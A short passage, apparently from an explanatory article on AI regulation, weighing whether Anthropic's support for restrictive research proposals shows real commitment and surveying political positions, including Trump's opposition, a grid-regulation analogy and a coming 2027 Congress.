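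The last two proposals would restrict the research on which Anthropic's business depends, so the company risks more by supporting them than by supporting a reporting rule. However, they would also apply to its competitors, and supporting a law carries little risk while it has no prospect of passing. Anthropic would show its commitment more clearly by continuing its support once legislators were considering a bill with real penalties.

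For now, Trump opposes federal legislation, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Mark Zuckerberg called the White House accord a start. Congress took years to act on the grid council's request for binding rules, and did so only after the blackout, which suggests that an industry's request may not be enough. A new Congress led by Democrats is due to take up AI safety in 2027, and Bill Gates has already asked it for a standalone AI regulator.
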